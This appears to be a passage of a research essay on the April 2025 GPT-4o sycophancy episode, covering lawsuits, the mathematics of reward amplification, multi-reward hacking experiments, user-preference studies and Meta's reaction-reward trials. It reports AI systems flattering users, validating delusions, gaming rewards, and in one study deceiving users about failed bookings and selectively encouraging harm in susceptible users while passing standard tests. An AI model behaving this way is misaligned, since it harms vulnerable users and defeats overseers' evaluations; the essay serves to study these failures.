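Parakhin's claim deserves some attention because of Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI, but he did not work at OpenAI. His claim also fits GPT-4o's longstanding sycophancy better than the sudden change in April, since a policy that was already in place cannot explain why HH was so much worse than GG.

Lambert wrote that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought the change was intentional and that OpenAI had reversed it only because of the backlash. Lambert disagreed, citing conversations with leading trainers of model behaviour at several laboratories, who had said they were not thinking about user retention at all. In the later ChinaTalk interview, Lambert was less firm and said that whether the change was "somewhat intentional" deserved examination.

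The Times reporting suggests why both sides could be partly right. The people training the model's behaviour may not have cared about retention, but the product team did, and by April 2025 it treated the rate at which users came back each day or week as an important measure. However, the *Model Spec* prohibited sycophancy, and OpenAI's own model behaviour team objected to HH before its release, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide plan to flatter users. A company that trains on users' approval and then picks the model users like best can make a sycophantic model without intending to.

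### What the lawsuits have added

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy was no accident. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), lawyers for Allan Brooks, a user who developed delusions, argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". They call the result "not a glitch" but a predictable consequence of deliberate choices.

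Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses OpenAI's own words to support a similar argument. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, came to believe he was Jesus Christ and later attempted suicide. His lawyers allege that GPT-4o encouraged the delusion, and they quote the company's admission that the model had "skewed" toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. But OpenAI was describing the late-April update, and the chats in the complaint took place in March. On 1 March, almost four weeks before even GG came out, GPT-4o allegedly told Lines that he might be experiencing a "divine calling". If the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o could validate a serious delusion well before April, which is another reason to doubt that the thumbs reward was the only cause.

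State governments have made related claims. Florida sued in June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state makes all its allegations, except those about the defendants' public statements, "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them first-hand. In October, eight more states sued, alleging that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). None of the cases is known to have produced the reward weights or an ablation.

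Private lawsuits and a state investigation could still produce more evidence. Tech Justice Law reports that a San Francisco court joined several of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding in February 2026, and plaintiffs in such cases can usually demand internal documents. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that investigators want details about ChatGPT's sycophancy and records of how the company keeps users engaged. The training records for HH and the versions it beat would be especially useful, because they could show which ingredients the most sycophantic versions had in common.

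## How can one added reward change behaviour so much?

Outsiders cannot measure how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed GPT-4o without OpenAI's training records, but they can work out what that kind of reward does to models in general. Shapira and colleagues did this for sycophancy. Their results give one precise way to interpret OpenAI's claim that the April changes weakened its primary reward signal.

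### How rewards change the odds of an answer

The standard training goal, average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model, has an exact solution. The starting model is the one that reinforcement learning begins with, after supervised fine-tuning, and β is again the optimisation pressure. For a prompt x and a response y:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z

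Here e is about 2.718, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training therefore makes high-scoring responses more likely without eliminating the others that the starting model might have written. A response that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however well it would have scored, so on this account rewards can only amplify sycophancy that the starting model was already capable of.

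Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

new odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to explain why reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. They point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 5, a reward lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a lead of 0.4 by 7.4, and a lead of 0.8 by 55. This exponential relationship is the main reason a modest extra reward can have a large effect.

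### A worked example

Suppose a user says something false, and the model can either correct the user or agree. All the numbers here are invented. The primary reward gives a correction 1.0 and agreement 0.6. The user-feedback reward gives a correction 0.3 and agreement 0.9. The developer puts a weight of w on feedback and 1 − w on the primary reward, so agreement's advantage is:

(0.6 + 0.3w) − (1.0 − 0.7w) = w − 0.4

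The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and β is 5.

| Weight on feedback (w) | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 13.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 29.2% |

In this example, the primary reward holds sycophancy in check when there is no feedback reward, and training cuts agreement from 20% to 3.3%. With a feedback weight of 0.3, agreement only falls to 13.2%, even though corrections still get a higher combined reward than agreement. If the developer's previous version came from the same starting model and had no feedback reward, users would now see four times as much sycophancy as before.

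A developer who checked only which answer got the higher reward would therefore see nothing wrong until w passed 0.4. By then, agreement would already be six times as common as before.

This can happen even if the developer does not reduce the primary reward. If it keeps that reward at full strength and adds the feedback reward at half strength, agreement's advantage is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, as in the second row of the table, and agreement again ends up at 13.2%. OpenAI's phrase about weakening the "influence" of its primary signal fits both reducing the primary reward and adding a second one. Han and colleagues describe the tradeoff they found at Meta as a limited "optimization budget".

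Training harder can reduce or increase agreement, depending on which answer gets the higher reward. Doubling β to 10 cuts agreement from 13.2% to 8.4% when w is 0.3, but raises it from 29.2% to 40.5% when w is 0.5.

### How two acceptable changes can fail together

The same sums show how changes that pass separate tests can fail once a developer combines them. Suppose the developer rejects any model that agrees with false claims more than 15% of the time, and the current version agrees 3.3% of the time, as in the first row of the table. Two teams propose changes:

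- **A feedback reward with a weight of 0.2.** On its own, this raises agreement to 8.4%.
- **Fresher training data.** This happens to make the starting model more agreeable, so it begins at 40% instead of 20%. On its own, this raises final agreement to 8.3%.

Each change passes on its own, but together they produce a model that agrees 19.7% of the time, which fails. A developer who added the two increases to the current rate would have expected about 13.4%, which would pass.

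The changes can have a large combined effect without interacting in any unusual way. Each multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so together they multiply the odds by about 7.2. Each change alone made the model noticeably worse, but not by enough to exceed the limit. Testing the combined model would catch the problem if the test measured sycophancy.

This example may explain what OpenAI meant when it said that changes which had "looked beneficial individually" may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It also uses numbers to illustrate the guess that fresher data left the primary reward with more to correct. But OpenAI has not said that its new data made the starting model more agreeable, and the example would work just as well with a different second change.

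### When does sycophancy rise?

Real responses don't come in two types with one fixed score each. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers the general case. For any behaviour that can be measured in a response:

change in the behaviour = covariance of the behaviour with e^(βr) ÷ Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have high values of e^(βr). The theorem applies to long answers or emoji as much as to sycophancy.

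When optimisation pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses earn more reward on average than correcting ones, and falls if they earn less. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in averages the mean reward gap. In the worked example, the gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls at any β, because all agreeing responses earn the same reward. In general, it reliably predicts the direction only when β is small.

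The theorem also shows why some answers barely change. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the size of the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always does the same thing. The reward that raises agreement from 20% to 29.2% in the table would raise it from 1% to only 1.6%. A model that almost always names Paris as the capital of France would probably keep doing so, but its assessment of a user's café idea could change a good deal.

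Shapira and colleagues write that confidence of this kind effectively eliminates the amplification. That is true under moderate pressure, but the formula shows that strong enough pressure still amplifies agreement. With a reward advantage of 0.5 and a β of 20, the odds of agreement grow about 22,000-fold, which raises agreement from 1% to over 99%.

Another complication is that a few rare responses with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, because e^(βr) grows so quickly. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small constructed case. In a version with invented numbers, every correction gets a reward of 1. Agreeing responses usually get 0, but one in a hundred, perhaps an especially charming one, gets 5. The average reward for agreement is therefore 0.05, far less than for correction. The starting model again agrees 20% of the time.

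At β = 0.5, training reduces agreement to 14.4%, as the average scores suggest. At β = 2, agreement rises to 88%, and nearly all the agreeing responses are the charming kind. A developer who looked only at average scores, or who tried the reward in a short, gentle training run, could conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

### How a reward comes to favour agreement

The theorems so far take the reward as given, but Shapira and colleagues also ask how a reward model trained on people's comparisons might come to reward agreement more than correction. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create this gap. For each such pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average has the same sign as the mean reward gap.

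A reward model can favour correction on average even when raters usually choose agreement, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time, and in the tenth, where the agreeing response is dreadful, they pick it 1% of the time. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it would be slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so the reward model would on average favour correction.

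This part of the theory does not apply directly to thumbs clicks, which involve no comparison, but the amplification theorem still applies because it holds for a reward from any source.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They reason that raters prefer responses that match their own beliefs, and someone who has just stated a misconception is certain to believe it. John Schulman suggested much the same about the April update. The paper does not test the conjecture, and whether real users' ratings favour agreement is a separate empirical question.

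### Testing the theory on public models

To see how often reward gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues used questions from existing tests, including 1,000 from the trivia set TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They added the two kinds of user pressure that Sharma and colleagues had used: a hesitant wrong guess (for example, that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising) and an "Are you sure?" challenge.

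The researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored all the responses with three public reward models trained on comparisons made by people. These reward models had between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Agreeing responses earned a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and corrections earned more on the rest. The share where agreement earned more was slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges. It was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

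These figures are approximate. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced a warmer or more assertive style, and the reward models may have scored responses higher for that style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Some prompts also contain no error to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

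The next experiment tested whether the gaps predict behaviour. The researchers split the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N, selects more strongly for reward as the number of answers grows. As the theory predicts, stronger selection made the chosen answers more sycophantic on the first set of prompts and less sycophantic on the second.

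The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which makes that result a little less impressive. But it does show that a gap measured on staged responses from one model carries over to another model's ordinary responses, which was not guaranteed.

Best-of-N also leaves the model unchanged. To study training, Shapira and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This is closer to what happened to GPT-4o, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. None of the experiments added a new reward to an existing one, so nobody has yet tested the worked example's central claim in this setting.

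### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimum, and Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model trained on unlimited data. Real training stops before reaching that optimum, and the model can only approximate the ideal distribution.

OpenAI's actual numbers are also unknown, including how often GPT-4o agreed with false claims before reinforcement learning. Outside evidence on that rate is little help. Yao and colleagues point out that an early finding of sycophancy in pre-trained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. We therefore cannot tell from the formula whether the combined reward for HH favoured agreement or just discouraged it less than before, either of which could have produced a sudden jump.

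The result also depends on the choice of β = 5. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss penalties as weak as 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. At that setting, a reward lead of just 0.01 would eventually multiply the odds by 22,000. Some developers drop the penalty altogether. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent papers that argue for this, although its own experiments kept the penalty because it made training more stable. Without a penalty, the ideal solution always gives the highest-scoring answer, so agreement in the worked example would go from 0% at w = 0.39 to 100% at w = 0.41.

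Experiments with several rewards suggest that real training can be worse than the smooth formula implies. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Each reward was reasonable on its own, but format and length were much easier to satisfy than correctness.

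Giving the easy reward a small weight does not always prevent this. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a small model called Qwen3-1.7B. When trained for correctness alone, the model solved 48% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. Putting a 10% weight on keeping answers under 200 tokens (word fragments) cut that to 20% and shortened the average answer from 328 tokens to 40.

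Part of the cause is the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only in the easy reward. Rescaling then makes a difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1, so giving the easy reward a small weight doesn't limit its influence on the hardest problems.

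In this setting, Lambert's rule about the simplest reward nearly holds, even when that reward has little weight. It is uncertain how far this applies to GPT-4o, because Li and colleagues used artificial extra rewards on problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI's longer post does not name the training algorithm.

Their results also make it hard to recommend any particular weight as safe. In another test, they gave a weight of 0.1 to a deliberately silly reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer. The reward barely changed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two models, which solved 62% of the problems, against 63% without it. Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4%. For the smaller model, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 only delayed the collapse.

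## Do users reward flattery, and what happened when other developers trained on their reactions?

A user-feedback reward makes a model more sycophantic only if users' reactions favour sycophantic answers. Many commentators on the April update assume that they do. Recent research suggests that people prefer agreeable answers on average, but by a small margin that depends on who is judging and what the user has said. None of this research uses feedback clicks from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI has not published.

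### What people choose when they compare answers

Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy partly to human preferences. But preferring agreement does no harm when the user is right, so the answers people choose when the user is wrong matter most.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined this in three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, usually between responses from two different models. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study how values differ, annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

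The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

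| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak. Ties were the most common result in every collection, from 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Among the pairs that differed, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Strong optimisation could still turn this weak preference into a large change in behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 59% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. At a β of 5, that gap would make the odds of an agreeable answer about six times higher.

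Some of the preference was justified. People favoured agreement with valid factual claims by about 14 points in two of the collections, so a model trained on those choices would partly be learning to confirm true statements. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it might also learn that agreeing generally scores well, and so agree with users who are wrong.

The collections differ most when users are wrong. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response to invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, their strongest preference in the table, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. As the claims became more consequential, the preference for the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

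Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is the most like ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. John Schulman has suggested that this encourages sycophancy, and the Chatbot Arena results fit his suggestion. But they are weak evidence for it, because the collections also differ in their raters, instructions and topics.

The 23.4-point figure also needs some caution. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, chance alone could move a gap by more than ten points in either direction. The two responses usually came from different models, so a voter may have chosen the more agreeable one because it was also clearer or more accurate. The researchers also didn't train a model on these choices to see whether it became more sycophantic.

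### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments can vary how agreeable an answer is while keeping other things much the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read a reply that approved of what they had done, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

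Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People who chatted with the approving version also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

The approving advice may have been worse for them. After the live chats, people who had received it were about 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving advice.

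However, the two live chatbots differed starkly. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one chatbot and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" in the other, which few people would enjoy talking to for eight rounds.

The experiments show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer flattery to tactful criticism. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, and found that readers often took neutral replies as approval anyway. They had also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some people who received approval may have deserved it.

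In a smaller experiment with a milder contrast, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) gave 24 students two chatbots to help them fix faulty machine-learning code. One confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them, but they were designed to behave alike when the student had made no mistake. Students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference.

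With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for either chatbot. Even if users had no preference, a reward model trained on their ratings would not learn to penalise the chatbot that left them worse off.

In all of these studies, the researchers asked people for a verdict, and nearly everyone gave one. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is voluntary, and the few users who click may be unusually delighted, annoyed or polite. Survey preferences therefore may not reliably predict what a model would learn from a reward based on clicks. Meta has published results from training on voluntary reactions.

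### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues ran the closest public equivalent of what OpenAI did in April 2025. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a different weight on users' heart reactions, then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the three. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
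|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the higher reward weight received 28% more hearts than the version without the reward. That is only about 280 extra hearts per million responses, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is much less certain (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%). The confidence intervals for both increases are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated each prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

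The most obvious change was in tone. The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their responses stayed about the same length. When one user expressed thanks, the original model wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the model trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

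The models also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, but in one of their examples from that version, the model answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

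These goodbyes reflect the habits of people who leave hearts on Meta AI. Another button on another product would have its own accidental associations, so we can't predict from this experiment exactly what a thumbs reward would teach GPT-4o. But it shows that a model can learn such an association even when the reaction reward has a fairly small weight and the developer also rewards helpfulness and safety.

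The reward model's failings are perhaps more relevant to what happened in April. It predicted hearts very well: across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions from real users. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom react warmly to being turned down. The researchers filtered such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference. A developer could therefore mistake a reward that accurately predicts users' reactions for one that measures the quality of the answers.

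Another of their experiments is more encouraging for click-based rewards. A user who clicks is rating one answer without comparing it to another. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better response than one trained on the full pairs, so the lack of a second answer may not be a serious problem in itself. But the annotators had seen both responses, so their labels would have lacked most of the biases of real clicks.

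Han and colleagues also found that reactions were linked to whether people kept using the product. New users whose first-day rate of thumbs-up clicks was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in their second week. For hearts, the odds were 8% higher. This gives developers a reason to think that clicks reflect more than a passing mood. However, people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would.

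In one respect, Meta's experiment is close to the ablation that OpenAI has never published. It makes OpenAI's account more plausible, because a reaction reward with a minor weight changed the chatbot's personality in ordinary use. But a cheerful goodbye is very different from praising someone for stopping their medication, and the researchers did not measure sycophancy, such as whether the heart-trained models agreed with more false claims or approved more bad plans. Meta also rewarded only hearts, while OpenAI said that its signal included thumbs-down clicks too, which might have restrained some of the flattery.

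Each training run in Meta's experiment took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so an ablation of the April update might take more compute, but Meta's figure suggests that OpenAI has the resources to run one.

### Meta's failed twelfth version

Another Meta team was more wary of clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of the team's model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people took part) and its depth (how much participants used the model).

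The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes. It concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it has just written. Their biases left them open to reward hacking. Their scores reflected when people tend to click and in what kinds of chat. Their scores also depended too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, so a mediocre answer could score well because the previous three had been good.

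The researchers write that users' habit of clicking a reaction at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, reproduced the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT. This is a reasonable guess about OpenAI's data, but their only source for the comparison is OpenAI's own post. They also don't report how large any of the biases were, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

The paper's most striking result is the failure of V12, the twelfth version, which Meta released in November 2024. V12 hardly changed the breadth of engagement and reduced its depth by 2.9%. The team's reward model had given it mixed results. This model compared each new version's answers with the previous version's, using conversations from real users and internal testers. The win rates below are the shares of comparisons in which the model rated the new version's answer higher.

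| Version | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

V12 had the highest score of any version on users' chats and the lowest on internal ones. The researchers concluded that it had overfitted, learning to give answers that the reward model scored highly on familiar kinds of conversation but that people did not find more engaging.

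The researchers never say that they trained V12 on clicks, although they give its failure as one reason for keeping user reactions out of direct reinforcement learning. Their reward relied mainly on a preference model trained on human annotators' comparisons, and less on predictions of user reactions. Both of V12's diverging scores came from preference models. Clicks may have contributed to the failure, but the published evidence mostly shows that training can also overfit a reward built from careful human comparisons. That counts slightly against blaming the April update on thumbs clicks just because clicks are noisy.

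The lesson Meta drew from V12 is also less well supported than it seems. The team decided that win rates should stay below 65% and wrote that V13 to V15 met this limit. But its own results show that V14 reached 68.1% on users' chats and was one of the most successful versions. V11 had also exceeded the limit without trouble. V12 differs from the other versions much more clearly in the 27-point gap between its two scores, although a single failure is weak evidence for any rule.

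Differences in method explain much of the two Meta teams' apparent disagreement about whether to train on reactions. Han and colleagues had the model write four answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. The *CharacterFlywheel* team allowed something similar, using predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued chats to help choose good answers for the model to imitate, but it ruled out using those predictions directly as rewards in online reinforcement learning. OpenAI described its thumbs signal as an additional reward, which sounds closer to the use that this team rejected.

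The same team found that a model's style can change for reasons other than the reward. In one test, they removed every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on.

Meta paired its heart reward with its own set of prompts from real users, so part of the bubbly tone may have come from those conversations rather than from the reward. Similarly, if the fresher data in OpenAI's April update contained many chats with GG or earlier versions of GPT-4o, HH may have picked up some of its flattery from them. OpenAI has not described the data, so this is only a possibility.

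### When only a few users reward bad answers

Meta's results are mostly averages over all users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a small minority of users rewards harmful answers. The paper, which now reads like a fairly specific warning, appeared in November 2024, five months before the April update.

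The researchers used language models to play the users, since training a chatbot to give real people dangerous advice would have been unethical. The simulated users wrote to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave its responses positive or negative feedback. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label on each response, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click, rather than a comparison between two responses. The conversations covered four situations: therapy-style chats, political questions, advice on whether to try something harmful, and travel bookings that failed without the user seeing the error.

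At first, every simulated user was open to manipulation. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through. The model had already had safety training, and almost all of its behavior was acceptable at the start. Nobody had given it examples of these answers. They arose by random variation, and the feedback made them more common. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

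The researchers then made the therapy chats more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving sensible advice to the other 98%, because this earned more reward than treating everyone the same. It could identify the gullible users from other details in the descriptions, even without being told who they were.

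Standard tests were poor at detecting this. The researchers ran the trained models on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Scores often barely differed from the original model's, even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% had done so, there was no difference.

This experiment resembles ChatGPT much less than Meta's did. User feedback was the only reward in the basic setup, with no equivalent of OpenAI's primary reward signal to restrain it, and the researchers kept training until the reward stopped rising. They decided in advance which users would approve of harmful advice, so the experiment cannot measure how many real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that a few such people are enough for a model to learn to give harmful advice. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings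 from real annotators made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

The work shows that rewarding clicks could in principle produce a model that treats susceptible people differently. Such a model would need clues about who was susceptible, and ChatGPT's memory could supply them, as Williams and colleagues note. But there is no evidence that the HH version of GPT-4o did this, and the public examples suggest that it flattered users indiscriminately. It praised joke business ideas and misspelled questions about IQ, which is largely why users noticed within a weekend. If it had flattered only the most vulnerable 2%, users would have posted far fewer screenshots, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to withdraw it.

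## Why did the change reach beyond flattery to delusions, anger and risky plans?

OpenAI's second post on the rollback says the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A reward based on thumbs clicks could have had such broad effects in two ways. The model may have learned a general disposition to please people from clicks that rewarded it in only some kinds of conversation. Or the clicks may have rewarded each of these behaviours directly, without any need for generalisation, because people click in every kind of conversation.

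If user feedback rewarded each behaviour directly, OpenAI might have prevented the worst answers by leaving emotional and medical conversations out of the reward. That may not have worked if the model learned a general disposition, because feedback on poems and business plans could have been enough to cause those answers.

### How clicks could reward each behaviour directly

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the formula for how a reward changes the odds of an answer applies to each prompt separately, so a reward for praising poems has no effect on answers about medication. Sycophancy rises on the prompts where the reward favours it, so a reward that favours it on many kinds of prompt produces broad sycophancy without any generalisation from one kind to another.

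The clicks probably came from a wide range of conversations, because OpenAI wrote after the rollback that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Someone furious with their partner may well click thumbs up on a reply that takes their side.

Human preference data give this some support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. On disputed claims about the nature of AI, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 12.1 percentage points. People who believe a chatbot is revealing the mysteries of the universe probably don't invite correction, so both results fit the more alarming reports about ChatGPT. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether feedback from its users follows the same pattern.

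Rare conversations are harder to explain this way. Few people tell ChatGPT that their family is sending radio signals through the walls, and only some of those who do will click a feedback button afterwards. The reward model's training data would have included few such examples, if any, so it would have scored these answers by their resemblance to more ordinary ones. This is also generalisation, but in the reward model rather than the chatbot.

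Under either explanation, the clicks could have strengthened a broad tendency that GPT-4o already had. *Don't Blame The Preferences* followed three open models through training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began.

### The goblin reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that changed its models well outside the setting where it applied. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt asking for playful language. OpenAI rewarded that style in training only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing those words above answers to the same problem without them.

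Staff then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If prompts were independent, as in the formula, the rate without the Nerdy prompt would not have changed. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of conversation can change its answers in another.

Nerdy answers still had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per response as ChatGPT's other answers. They made up 2.5% of its responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions.

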